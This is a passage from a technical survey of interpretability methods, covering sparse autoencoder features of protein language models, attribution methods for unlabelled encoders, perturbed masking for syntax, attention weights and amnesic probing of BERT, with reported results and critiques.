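Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on each of the six layers of the smallest ESM-2 model, whose vectors each have 320 numbers. Each autoencoder had 10,240 features and learned from a sample of 5 million proteins. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts mark binding sites, domains (distinct parts of a protein, often hundreds of amino acids long) and other regions.

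Simon and Zou scored a feature against a concept by treating the feature as "on" wherever its activation passed a threshold, then computing an F1 score. Ordinary recall would penalise narrow features. One feature responds to just two positions in tyrosine recombinase domains. It made no false detections in the test set, but it covered so little of each domain that its recall was 0.011, which gives an F1 score of 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the feature was on anywhere inside it, while still computing precision over individual amino acids. This raises the feature's F1 score to 1.0. A high score therefore means that a feature reliably marks a domain, even if it covers only a small part of it.

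A feature matched a concept if its F1 score exceeded 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched, compared with at most 46 single neurons (the individual numbers in ESM-2's vectors). These raw counts favor the autoencoder because it has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons. As proportions, about 25% of features and 14% of neurons matched. Many features match the same concept, so the number of different concepts is more informative. It rose from 15 with neurons to 143 with features, which supports the idea that ESM-2 stores most of these concepts in superposition.

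Simon and Zou also used the annotations before this final comparison. They trained 20 autoencoders per layer with different settings and kept the one whose features best matched Swiss-Prot on part of the data. The labels therefore affected which set of features they reported, although they did not shape any individual feature. *ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses annotations during training to tie chosen features to chosen concepts. This can make features easier to interpret, but a match with those concepts is no longer evidence that the encoder's vectors separate them without supervision.

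Most features match nothing in Swiss-Prot. For 1,200 features, Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet examples of proteins with strong and weak activations and had it describe each feature. Claude then used the descriptions to predict how strongly the features would activate on other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72. This tests whether a description identifies the right proteins, but not the right positions within them.

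A mismatch can also occur because the database is missing an annotation. One feature marks a single amino acid in a motif called the Nudix box. All but one of the proteins with high activations had the annotation. A second database, InterPro, lists the motif for the remaining protein, so the feature's detection was correct even though it was treated as an error in the F1 score.

Annotated features also agree with some laboratory measurements. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* found that the more positions at which a mutation reduced a feature's activation below its normal level, the more function the protein had lost in experiments. The features had been learned and annotated without data from those experiments.

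### Protein families and larger models

In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) applied top-k autoencoders to the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 and released InterProt, a tool for viewing the features. Some features are general, such as one that responds to disordered regions (stretches without a fixed shape) in many kinds of protein. Others are specific to one protein family, such as one that responds strongly to the central helix of beta-lactamases and only weakly to similar structures in other proteins.

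Adams and colleagues called a feature family-specific if its activation identified members of a family with an F1 score above 0.7. They found more such features when they allowed fewer features to be active at once and when they made the autoencoder larger. The number of family-specific features therefore depends on the autoencoder's settings as well as on the encoder.

*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, March 2025) extended the method to the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2. With autoencoders of equal size, features from this model matched 233 of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts, while features from the smallest ESM-2 matched 72 or 95, depending on the type of autoencoder. Simon and Zou had matched 143 concepts with the same small model, so such counts are only comparable within a study. The larger model's features matched about 76% of domain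 concepts, where its advantage was greatest, but only about 15% of short motifs.

One of the two types was a Matryoshka autoencoder, which has to rebuild the vector several times from nested groups of features. If x̂⁽ᵐ⁾ is the vector rebuilt from the first m features, its main loss is

Σₘ ‖x − x̂⁽ᵐ⁾‖²,

where the sum runs over the chosen group sizes. This encourages the first features to be general and leaves the details to later ones. On the large model it matched the same number of concepts as a plain top-k autoencoder.

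Parsan and colleagues also measured how much information the features lose. They replaced the vectors at layer 18 with ones rebuilt from the features, ran the rest of the network and measured the increase in its loss when predicting amino acids. With fewer than 10 active features per amino acid, the loss rose by about 2.5 to 3.0. Giving all 20 amino acids equal probability would produce a total loss of only 3.0 (in natural logarithms), so the rebuilt vectors were almost useless for prediction. With more than 100 active features, the increase was close to zero for the top-k and Matryoshka autoencoders.

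For structure they used ESMFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from ESM-2's vectors. The table shows the average distance between the predicted and experimental positions of the protein's backbone, in ångströms, for 17 proteins:

| Input to ESMFold | Average error |
|---|---|
| All layers of ESM-2 | 3.1 |
| Layer 36 only | 2.9 |
| Layer 36, rebuilt by the autoencoder | 3.2 |
| No ESM-2 vectors | 15.1 |

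Rebuilding the vectors barely changes the average error, but it changes individual predictions. The structures predicted from the original and rebuilt layer differed by 3.1 ångströms on average, with a standard deviation of 4.4, so the difference was large for some proteins.

### Supervised predictors that use the features

Simon and Zou, and Parsan and colleagues, score each feature against existing annotations using only a threshold. Other studies train a predictor on the features, which can show how useful they are together but brings back the problems of interpreting a probe.

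Adams and colleagues trained linear probes on ESM-2's vectors and on the sparse features for four tasks, such as predicting where in the cell a protein ends up and how well it withstands heat. Accuracy was similar for both inputs, though the sparse features did better in most layers at predicting secondary structure (whether an amino acid lies in a helix, a strand or neither). That gain can arise without the autoencoder adding information, because its top-k step is nonlinear and so a linear probe on the features is a nonlinear probe on the original vector. Kantamneni and colleagues found in 2025 that sparse features from language models gave no consistent gain over ordinary probes.

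The features do often let a researcher interpret the probe's largest weights. In layer 4, the feature with the most weight for predicting a helix detects proline, an amino acid that often sits at the ends of helices. The top feature for disordered regions responds to the beginning of the protein, where such regions are common. Probes for heat stability relied mainly on a protein's amino acid composition, such as how little glutamine it has. An ordinary probe could have learned the same shortcuts, but a researcher could not have seen them in its weights.

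Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, used published features from ESMC, a protein language model with 6 billion parameters. Its autoencoder has 16,384 features, each with a description written by GPT-5. Hu and colleagues trained logistic regression on 3,894 enzymes and tested it on 974 more, from 161 classes in all:

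| Method | Correct class |
|---|---|
| Presence or absence of each three-letter sequence | 57.3% |
| BLASTp, which copies the label of the most similar known sequence | 80.5% |
| Sparse features, on or off | 78.9% |
| Sparse features, on or off and with activation strength | 85.6% |

The logistic regression was trained on enzyme labels, so the paper's claim that the method needs no task-specific training holds only for ESMC and its autoencoder. The method's lead over BLASTp comes from the 123 test proteins for which BLASTp found no match, which were counted as errors. BLASTp was right about 92% of the time on the others. The results include no classifier trained on ESMC's original vectors, so they do not show whether the sparse features helped or whether any good use of ESMC would have done as well.

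Hu and colleagues also looked for features that distinguish broad types of enzyme. The best feature for hydrolases has a plausible description, the geometry of a known catalytic site. But its reported mutual information and the share of hydrolases in the data imply that it removes less than 5% of the uncertainty about whether an enzyme is a hydrolase. The classifier's accuracy must come from combining many features, so a short list of well-described ones explains only a small part of it.

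In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) used a protein's local shape to predict where features are active, rather than the reverse. They trained a classifier for each feature of the smallest ESM-2, using 44 measurements, such as curvature and twist, from a window of 21 amino acids. They compared the results with those from 100 random shuffles of the active positions.

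They measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about 0.01 for random guesses here, because a feature is active at only about 1% of positions. The last column of the table combines the two before it:

| Layer | Features significantly linked to geometry | Share of these scoring above 0.3 | Share of all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.4% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 92.8% | 18.3% | 17.0% |
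| 6 | 94.5% | 8.1% | 7.7% |

Nearly all features have some relation to local shape, but shape predicts only a small minority of them reasonably well. For that minority, geometry can add detail to a database label. Four features in layer 4 are labeled with the same kinase domain, but each is active in a different part of it. The structures mostly came from AlphaFold, another prediction model, though Setlur and colleagues checked a few against experimental structures.

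It also matters which model the features come from. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* extracted sparse features from a protein model after fine-tuning it to predict the heat stability of nanobodies (small antibody fragments), so features related to stability may be a product of the fine-tuning.

### Patterns that change with the dataset

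People often name a feature or neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can mislead. They ran a large set of sentences through BERT and read those that most activated one neuron in the final layer. These sentences shared a clear pattern, but with sentences from another dataset, the same neuron seemed to stand for something else.

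Suppose, for example, that a direction responds equally to complaints and to sums of money. In product reviews that rarely mention prices, the sentences that activate it most strongly would all be complaints. In financial news, they would all be about large sums. Someone who saw only one of these lists could wrongly conclude that the direction responds to a single topic. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this illusion to the geometry of BERT's representation space and to the narrow range of sentences in any common corpus. They recommend testing on several datasets.

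The experiment studied neurons and directions in BERT, not sparse autoencoders, which researchers developed partly because neurons mix concepts. But sparse features can have the same problem. *LAMBDA* tested a published feature of the DNA model Evo 2, which the model's developers had linked to prophages (viral DNA inside bacterial genomes). The feature marked prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its correlation with the true prophage labels was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2 for the task.

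Scoring by F1 is safer than reading the top examples because it also penalizes activations in the wrong places, though it covers only the proteins in the database. Setlur and colleagues also tested their geometric classifiers on proteins outside Swiss-Prot, known only from DNA collected in the environment. Between 1.7% and 4.1% of features, depending on the layer, had a median score above 0.5 on these proteins. For those features, the link to shape is unlikely to be an artifact of Swiss-Prot.

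### Shuffled weights and repeated training

Sparse autoencoders also find interpretable features in networks with randomized weights. Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices and trained new autoencoders on the resulting vectors. None of the new features matched a biological concept from Swiss-Prot, but hundreds matched individual amino acids. Like the untrained encoders in probing experiments, a shuffled network can still pass on the identity of each input amino acid. Simon and Zou note that others have reported similar results for text models.

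The control strongly supports the main finding. It had as many features to choose from as the real model but produced no matches, so the size of the autoencoder can't explain the real model's 2,548. The researchers tried only 6 settings per layer for the control, compared with 20 for the real model, but this is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

The same control weakens the evidence from simpler features. Models with shuffled weights also produce features like the glutamine one that helped Adams and colleagues' probe predict heat stability. In *SAE-RNA*, Kim and Nam (2026) examined a language model for RNA, whose sequences use four letters. Many of the features they found respond to runs of one letter. They labelled one of these "Poly-G" and linked it to stems, a common structure in folded RNA, because about 55% of its activity occurred in stems. Readers can't tell whether 55% is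 high without knowing how much of the RNA consists of stems. Kim and Nam present their method as exploratory and recommend further validation.

A feature may also fail to recur when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this in ten text generators. They counted a feature as recurring if another run contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it, and ranked features by how much removing each one raised the model's loss. In the most affected models, an average of about 47 of the 50 most important features failed to recur, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

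The cause was a single direction that accounts for most of the variance in these models' vectors. A top-k autoencoder can rebuild this direction from many different combinations of features, and each run finds another one. The direction also inflates the usual measure of quality. If it holds a share w of the variance and the autoencoder rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of the total variance ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share of the rest.

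For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Removing the direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised recurrence among the top 50 features to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Autoencoders with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty did not have this problem with their most important features.

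Simon and Zou used a sparsity penalty, as did Setlur and colleagues. Adams and colleagues, Parsan and colleagues, and the developers of ESMC's autoencoder used top-k rules. Delisle and Tan did not test encoders, but the problem may well occur in them too, because a few dimensions dominate BERT's cosine similarities. Training the autoencoder twice would reveal it. Even with the correction, only 44% to 68% of all features recurred, so a single run gives one of many possible lists of features.

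### From an annotated feature to a prediction

One of Simon and Zou's features detects a barrel-shaped structure found in certain receptors with an F1 score of 0.998. Since shuffled weights produce no such features, pretraining must have made the structure available in ESM-2's vectors. The feature is also evidence that the vectors represent the structure in a simple form, because a threshold on one activation is enough to detect it. A probe with hundreds of weights would be weaker evidence of that.

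The autoencoder's training rewards features that reconstruct variance, whether or not that variance affects a prediction, so the match does not show that ESM-2 uses the structure to predict hidden amino acids. A direction with little variance may get no feature, even if it strongly affects the prediction. Parsan and colleagues' reconstructed vectors preserved the predictions when more than 100 features were active. The features together therefore contain most of the information needed for the predictions, but this result does not identify which features matter.

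Simon and Zou analysed only the vectors of visible amino acids. A feature found there can affect the prediction for a gap only if later layers carry its information to the gap. Simon and Zou did find that raising some features at one position changed the predicted amino acid at another, and Setlur and colleagues shifted ESM-2's predictions of which amino acids touch by removing features. Unlike annotations alone, these interventions are evidence that the model uses the features they changed.

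## Tracing a representation back to the input words

Probes, distances and sparse features describe what a representation contains, but they don't identify the input words responsible for it. Attribution methods can identify those words for a trained classifier. Gradient methods measure how quickly a class score changes as a word's input vector changes, and perturbation methods remove words and measure how far the score falls. Both kinds of method need a single number to explain. An encoder without a task head returns a vector whose coordinates have no predefined meaning, so ranking words by their effect on a single coordinate would be useless to a reader. Adding a randomly initialised head produces a score, but the score is arbitrary.

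Researchers therefore have to choose a number themselves, and their choice determines what the attribution explains. For example, an imaginary encoder outputs two coordinates. The first is 3 if the text contains "kettle" and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 for "awful", −1 for "excellent" and 0 otherwise. "Awful kettle" has the vector (3, 1), and deleting a word removes its contribution. Whether "awful" or "kettle" matters more depends on the number chosen.

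### Label-free importance

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, use the inner product of the original vector with the vector of a changed input:

g(x̃) = f(x) · f(x̃),

where f is the encoder, x the original text and x̃ a changed version of it. The vector f(x) stays fixed. An ordinary attribution method then explains g as if it were a class score, and a word is important if changing it greatly reduces the inner product.

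For "awful kettle", g is 10 with both words, 1 without "kettle", 9 without "awful" and 0 without either. "Kettle" gets an importance of 9 and "awful" an importance of 1, which add up to 10, the squared length of the vector. Crabbé and van der Schaar proved that the importances always sum to the squared length, apart from a constant baseline, if the attribution method is linear in the function it explains and its scores add up to that function's value. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two widely used methods, meet both conditions.

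Each coordinate is multiplied by itself, so large coordinates get disproportionate weight. The first coordinate is three times the second but receives nine times the importance. In BERT, a single dimension can produce most of the cosine similarity between words, so label-free scores might mainly explain that dimension.

A plain gradient is also a poor attribution method here. At the original text, the gradient of g is half the gradient of the vector's squared length, so it measures only how each word affects the length. If all vectors had the same length, every word would get a score of zero. Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging gradients along a path from an uninformative input to the real one. Cosine similarity causes a related problem for methods that pass importance back layer by layer. Their scores would add up to zero, because lengthening a vector doesn't change its cosine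 with another. *HiLRP* (2026), which explains image encoders, solves this by treating the lengths in the cosine's denominator as constants.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested their method on encoders of handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and small photographs. They replaced the pixels or time steps with the highest importance scores with a neutral value and measured how far the vector moved. The vector moved much further than when they replaced random ones, and Integrated Gradients gave the best results. This is a consistency check, since the scores are based on changes in the vector, and it does not show that the important inputs matter for any task. None of the tests used text.

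They also compared the importance maps of encoders trained on the digits for different purposes. The maps of three encoders trained without labels had correlations of 0.31 to 0.39 with one another, and 0.32 to 0.44 with the maps of an encoder trained to classify the digits. An explanation of one encoder is therefore a weak guide to another, even on the same images.

### Importance relative to chosen examples

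Label-free importance treats every movement away from the original vector alike. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, object that some of these movements may mean nothing to a person. Their method, COCOA, uses two sets of examples, a corpus C that has the property of interest and a foil F that serves as a contrast:

γ(x) = average cosine of f(x) with C − average cosine of f(x) with F.

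This score is the inner product of f(x), scaled to length 1, and a fixed direction that points from the foil towards the corpus. If the corpus is "awful kettle" and the foil is "excellent kettle", the direction is (0, 0.63), which depends only on sentiment. The score for "awful kettle" is 0.2. Removing "awful" lowers it to 0, and removing "kettle" raises it to 0.63, because the remaining vector has only a sentiment component. "Awful" therefore ranks above "kettle", the reverse of the ranking from label-free importance.

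Lin and colleagues tested this on an encoder that had learned from small photographs without labels. Starting from a blurred photo, they restored the most important pixels first and tracked the probability that a linear classifier gave to a chosen class. For the photo's own class, the probability averaged 0.63 with label-free scores, 0.66 with COCOA and 0.33 with pixels in random order. For a different class, it averaged 0.04 with label-free scores, 0.11 with COCOA and 0.07 with random order. Label-free scores were therefore worse than random order at finding the pixels that made a photo resemble a different class.

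COCOA needs someone to choose the examples, which reintroduces labels. Its fixed direction is in effect a linear probe computed from two averages. Lin and colleagues note that COCOA can't explain a property the encoder hasn't learned, so it makes sense to check first that the property is decodable.

### Which training examples matter

Importance can also be assigned to training examples, and Crabbé and van der Schaar adapt two kinds of method for this. The simpler kind looks for the training examples whose vectors are nearest to the vector being explained. A variant rebuilds that vector as a weighted average of training vectors,

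f(x) ≈ Σₙ wₙ f(xₙ),

where the weights are not negative and add up to 1. An example with a large weight is important.

The other kind estimates how the loss on x would change if the encoder had been trained without a given example. An exact answer would require retraining, so these methods approximate it from gradients of the loss. For a model trained without labels, the pretraining loss replaces the classification loss. The pretraining loss also depends on parts of the network that developers later discard, such as BERT's masked-word head, so Crabbé and van der Schaar count only changes in the encoder's weights.

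In their tests, the most important training examples shared the test example's label far more often than the least important ones did. Methods based on nearby vectors usually did better than those based on the loss, but only the loss-based methods estimate what an example contributed to training. Nearby vectors show which texts the encoder represents alike, and these can include a review that BERT never saw in pretraining.

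### Perturbed masking

A masked language model offers a more natural way to remove a word, because its training has prepared it for gaps. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, measured the effect of one word on another in two steps. They hid word i and recorded the final vector at the gap. Then they hid word j as well and recorded the vector at gap i again. The impact of j on i is the distance between the two vectors:

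F(i, j) = ‖H(x without i)ᵢ − H(x without i and j)ᵢ‖.

Repeating this for every pair gives a table of impacts. A 20-word sentence needs 210 runs of the encoder, 20 with one word hidden and 190 with two.

To get a syntax tree from the table, Wu and colleagues assumed that the word on which another depends has a large impact on it. These are invented impacts for "The kettle leaked":

| Word hidden first | Impact of "the" | Impact of "kettle" | Impact of "leaked" |
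|---|---|---|---|
| The | – | 6 | 2 |
| kettle | 3 | – | 5 |
| leaked | 1 | 7 | – |

Suppose "leaked" is known to be the root. If "the" depends on "kettle" and "kettle" on "leaked", the total impact is 6 + 5 = 11. If both words depend on "leaked", the total is 7, and if "kettle" depends on "the" and "the" on "leaked", it is 5. The first tree has the highest total, and it is the correct one. For longer sentences, an algorithm by Jason Eisner finds the highest-scoring tree that has no crossing links.

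The table below gives the percentage of words whose head (the word they depend on) each method identified correctly. All methods were given the correct root. Wu and colleagues also tried using the change in the hidden word's probability instead of the distance.

| Method | Newspaper sentences of up to 10 words | Sentences from a multilingual treebank |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, distance between vectors | 58.6 | 41.7 |
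| BERT, change in probability | 52.7 | 34.1 |
| Every word depends on the next | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| Every word depends on the previous one | 20.6 | 10.7 |
| BERT with random weights, distance | 16.9 | 10.2 |

Pretraining clearly matters, but BERT's lead over a chain of words is only 7 to 9 points. Some of the errors come from differing conventions, such as in "on Sunday", where BERT's tree has "on" as the head and the treebank has "Sunday". Ignoring the direction of the links raises BERT's score on the second set to 52.1, against 39.9 for the chain. For whole documents, where the units are clauses, BERT's trees did worse than a chain (34.2 against 41.5).

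Wu and colleagues reply that their scores are a lower bound on how much syntax BERT has learned, since their method is not fitted to the linguists' trees. That is fair, and Hewitt and Manning's structural probe recovered far more of the tree by learning from labelled examples. The two results are compatible if BERT's vectors encode the tree but the words that most affect a gap are often just its neighbours.

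Wu and colleagues also argue that BERT's own trees are useful. They gave the trees to a classifier that identifies the sentiment towards one aspect of a product, such as a laptop's screen. The classifier's accuracy was 76.0% on laptop reviews and 81.2% on restaurant reviews, compared with 76.1% and 81.0% using trees from a standard parser. But simple chains gave 74.4% and 80.8%, so this task hardly depends on a good tree.

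### The probability of the hidden word

The distance in perturbed masking includes movement along directions that barely affect the masked-word head. To explain the prediction itself, the number has to come from that head. Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021), in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, used

log [p(wᵢ | sentence without i) / p(wᵢ | sentence without i and j)],

which is the information that word j adds about word i, given the rest of the sentence. The logarithm makes a difference. A fall in probability from 0.5 to 0.25 and a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 both count as 1 bit, while the plain differences used by Wu and colleagues would be 0.25 and 0.01.

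Trees built from these scores contained 46% of the true links in newspaper text, ignoring direction. Linking neighbouring words recovered 49%, and random trees recovered 22%. In BERT's trees, 72% of links joined neighbouring words, compared with 49% of true links. The trees contained only 21% of the true links between words further apart. *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling* (2021) reported similar accuracy from a similar method but drew a more optimistic conclusion, because the accuracy matched that of classic parsers that learn without labelled trees.

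Hoover and colleagues conclude that statistical dependence is a poor predictor of grammatical links. But a low score for matching grammatical links does not indicate a bad model. In "the kettle leaked from the first day and I am very [MASK]", "leaked" should affect the prediction even though no grammatical link joins it to [MASK].

The method works better for patterns that restrict the choice of words. Rozner, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions*, studied sentences such as "It was so big that it fell over". That sentence requires "so", whereas "very" could replace it in "I was so certain that I saw you". A threshold on the probability that RoBERTa gave to "so" sorted 272 of 277 sentences into the correct pattern. The researchers had corrected or removed several examples after reviewing apparent errors, which slightly favours the method,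 but almost any threshold between 0.6 and 0.9 worked.

To find which words produce such a restriction, they hid a second word and compared the two full probability distributions for the gap. In "I was so excited that I saw you that I told my Mom", the second "that" introduces the result. Hiding it changed the prediction for "so" more than hiding the first "that" did, and the corresponding "that" had the largest effect in all 31 test sentences. These measures come from RoBERTa's own output, so they are direct evidence about which input words its masked-word head responds to, but they don't show what information inside the network carries the effect.

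### The similarity of two texts

The number traced back to the words can also be the similarity between the vectors of two texts. It depends on both texts, so each importance score belongs to a pair of words, one from each text. With the imaginary encoder, the vectors of "awful kettle" and "excellent kettle" have the inner product 3 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 8. The two occurrences of "kettle" contribute 9, and the pair "awful" and "excellent" contributes −1.

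In a real encoder, words interact and their contributions can't be read off so simply. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extended Integrated Gradients to pairs. For texts a and b with uninformative reference inputs r and s, the contribution of input coordinates i and j is

Aᵢⱼ = (a − r)ᵢ (JₐᵀJ_b)ᵢⱼ (b − s)ⱼ,

where Jₐ and J_b hold the encoder's average gradients along the paths from the references to the texts. Adding up the coordinates that belong to each word gives a table of word pairs, whose total equals the similarity score. In one example, the method correctly linked "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other.

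The total is exact only if the average covers enough steps. For one model, 50 steps kept the error near 0.005 when attributing to layer 9, but 2,500 were not enough for the earliest layers. The exact version also requires changing the model and fine-tuning it, so it no longer explains the pretrained encoder. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes a later approximation that works on unmodified models. According to the paper, this takes two backward passes per dimension, or 1,536 for the smaller BERT, and no method is guaranteed to be faithful to the model.

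Even a perfect attribution explains only the similarity score, and BERT's untuned scores agree poorly with human judgements, which can be a reason to examine them. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used a related method on an encoder of medical images and found that the encoder matched pairs of COVID-19 X-rays by the text printed on them. A classifier trained on the encoder's vectors had a balanced accuracy of 88.6% overall, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the COVID-negative images from the more varied of two sources. The printed text is a possible cause, and it was found without any diagnostic labels. The encoder was trained to match images with captions, so it is unknown whether the approach would work as well for BERT.

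### The output of a probe

A researcher who wants to know which words make sentiment decodable can train a probe and attribute its output. For a linear probe with direction a, the score is a · f(x), and its gradient with respect to the input is

aᵀJ,

where J is the encoder's gradient. The encoder determines J, but the probe's training data determine a, so the result explains the two together.

Suppose one probe for complaints learns the direction (0, 1). For "awful kettle", it gives "awful" an importance of 1 and "kettle" an importance of 0. A second probe learns (0.5, 1) from data in which most kettle reviews are complaints, and it gives "kettle" 1.5 and "awful" 1. The encoder is the same, and both probes may be accurate on their own data, but the second probe makes a product name look like the main sign of a complaint.

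Hoover and colleagues trained two part-of-speech probes on the smaller BERT, one in the ordinary way and one with a penalty on the amount of information it kept. They then built trees from how much hiding one word changed the probability of another word's tag. The trees contained 48% of the true links with the first probe and 41% with the second, although all the probes in the study reached between 92% and 98% accuracy in training.

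*Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) instead masked words around a target and measured the relative drop in a probe's accuracy, averaged over 247 tasks. Averaging reduces the effect of any one probe's quirks, but the results still describe only what probes can extract. A sensible precaution would be to train several probes on different samples and keep only the words that matter to all of them.

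### Attention weights

Attention weights can be used as importance scores without an extra number. They may be relevant because attention is the only route by which one word can affect another's vector. Wu and colleagues report that several studies found individual attention heads, the parallel units that compute these weights, track some grammatical relations better than chance. But in a 2019 reassessment, no head could recover whole syntax trees, and in papers from the same year, researchers disputed whether attention explains a model's predictions at all.

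One problem is that a weight is only part of a word's contribution. An attention head computes

output = Σⱼ αⱼ vⱼ,

where αⱼ is the weight on token j and vⱼ is a vector computed from that token. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5. Above the first layer, each token's vector also already mixes information from other tokens, so a large weight on "kettle" need not mean that the word "kettle" matters.

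In *Pitfalls of Dependency-Ready Decoding for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Berrayana, Malon and colleagues (2026) tested attention as a measure of dependence in models that write text by filling in gaps one after another. These models are much larger than BERT and generate whole answers, but they also predict hidden tokens from both sides. The researchers first confirmed that relevant context matters. In small Sudoku puzzles, one model's error rate on a cell was 1.0% when they revealed the cells that constrain it and 60.2% when they revealed the same number of unrelated cells.

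They then tested an existing method that next fills the gap that attends most to revealed tokens. If attention tracked dependence, this method would fill each Sudoku cell once the cells that constrain it were known. Instead, it mostly worked from left to right. On full-sized Sudoku it filled about 22% of cells correctly, the same as a strict left-to-right order, while choosing the gap with the most confident prediction gave about 40%. On mathematical word problems, the method and left-to-right order both scored 77%, compared with 64% for the confidence rule.

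## Testing what the masked-word prediction uses

If hiding a word changes the prediction for a gap, the word matters, but the test doesn't show which of its properties matter. "Kettles" could affect the prediction for a later gap because it is plural, because it is a noun or because it names a kitchen appliance. To tell these apart, researchers use erasure, which is designed to remove one property from the encoder's vectors without changing the text.

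### An example with two coordinates

Suppose the final vector at the gap in "the kettles [MASK] noisy" has only two coordinates. Coordinate a is 1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular. Coordinate b is 1 if the text is a complaint and −1 if it is praise. A linear probe can read either property with perfect accuracy. The masked-word head chooses between two words, giving "are" a score of 2a and "is" a score of −2a, so

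p(are) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4a)).

A complaint about kettles has the vector (a, b) = (1, 1), where a encodes number and b encodes sentiment, and the masked-word head gives "are" a probability of 0.98. Setting b to zero makes sentiment undecodable but leaves the probability at 0.98, while setting a to zero lowers it to 0.5. The head therefore uses number and does not use sentiment, although probes decode both with 100% accuracy.

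In a real encoder, the researcher has to find the right direction from data, which is risky when properties are correlated. Suppose number (a) and sentiment (b) agree in 87.5% of the texts, because most complaints happen to be about plural things. The average complaint is then at (0.75, 1) and the average piece of praise at (−0.75, −1), so the direction from one to the other includes number as well as sentiment. Removing everything along that direction turns (1, 1) into (0.16, −0.12), and the probability of "are" falls to 0.65. Although sentiment has no effect on the head's scores, this fall makes it look as if the head uses sentiment.

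### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this kind of test into a procedure with controls:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property. If it does no better than always guessing the most common label, there is nothing for the method to erase.
2. Edit the vectors until no new linear probe can predict the property.
3. Pass the edited vectors to the masked-word head and measure how often it still predicts the right word.
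4. Remove the same number of random directions instead, and compare the damage.
5. Give the correct labels back and check whether the accuracy recovers.

For the editing, they used iterative nullspace projection. A linear probe for a property with two values has one weight vector θ, and the projection

P = I − θθᵀ / ‖θ‖²

removes the part of every vector that lies along θ. That probe then gives all the vectors the same score. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so the researcher trains one on the edited vectors, removes its direction too, and continues. Elazar and colleagues stopped when a new probe came within one point of the accuracy of guessing the most common label. With more than two labels, each round removes one direction per label.

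The random control is necessary because removing hundreds of directions would harm almost any prediction. Only damage beyond what the control causes counts as evidence that the head uses the property. To address the correlation problem, Elazar and colleagues restored the labels by appending a 32-number code for the correct label to each edited vector and retraining the output layer. If accuracy recovered, they took the removal of the property to be enough to explain the drop.

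### Results for BERT

Elazar and colleagues tested six properties on the final layer of the smaller BERT. In the main experiment, the encoder sees every word and the head only has to reproduce it, which it does with 94% accuracy. All figures except the number of directions are percentages:

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property erased | Word accuracy, labels restored |
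|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (41 types of grammatical relation) | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech (45 labels) | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech (12 labels) | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 96.9 |

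A probe finds the starts of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for guessing, yet erasing this information leaves masked-word prediction accuracy at about 94%. Erasing coarse part of speech lowers prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, and random removal accounts for less than five points of that drop. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the damage from erasure (about 0.09). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and the erasures differ greatly in size, so the individual comparisons are better evidence.

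Restoring the dependency labels raises accuracy from 7.1% to 73.8%, but a label with 41 possible values cannot pick one word out of 30,000. Much of the recovery must come from the retrained output layer, which learns to identify words from the information that remains after erasure. Retraining the layer without the labels would show how much the labels contribute. The labels and the retraining also improve an unedited BERT by 3 to 4 points, which is why several figures in the column for restored labels exceed 94%.

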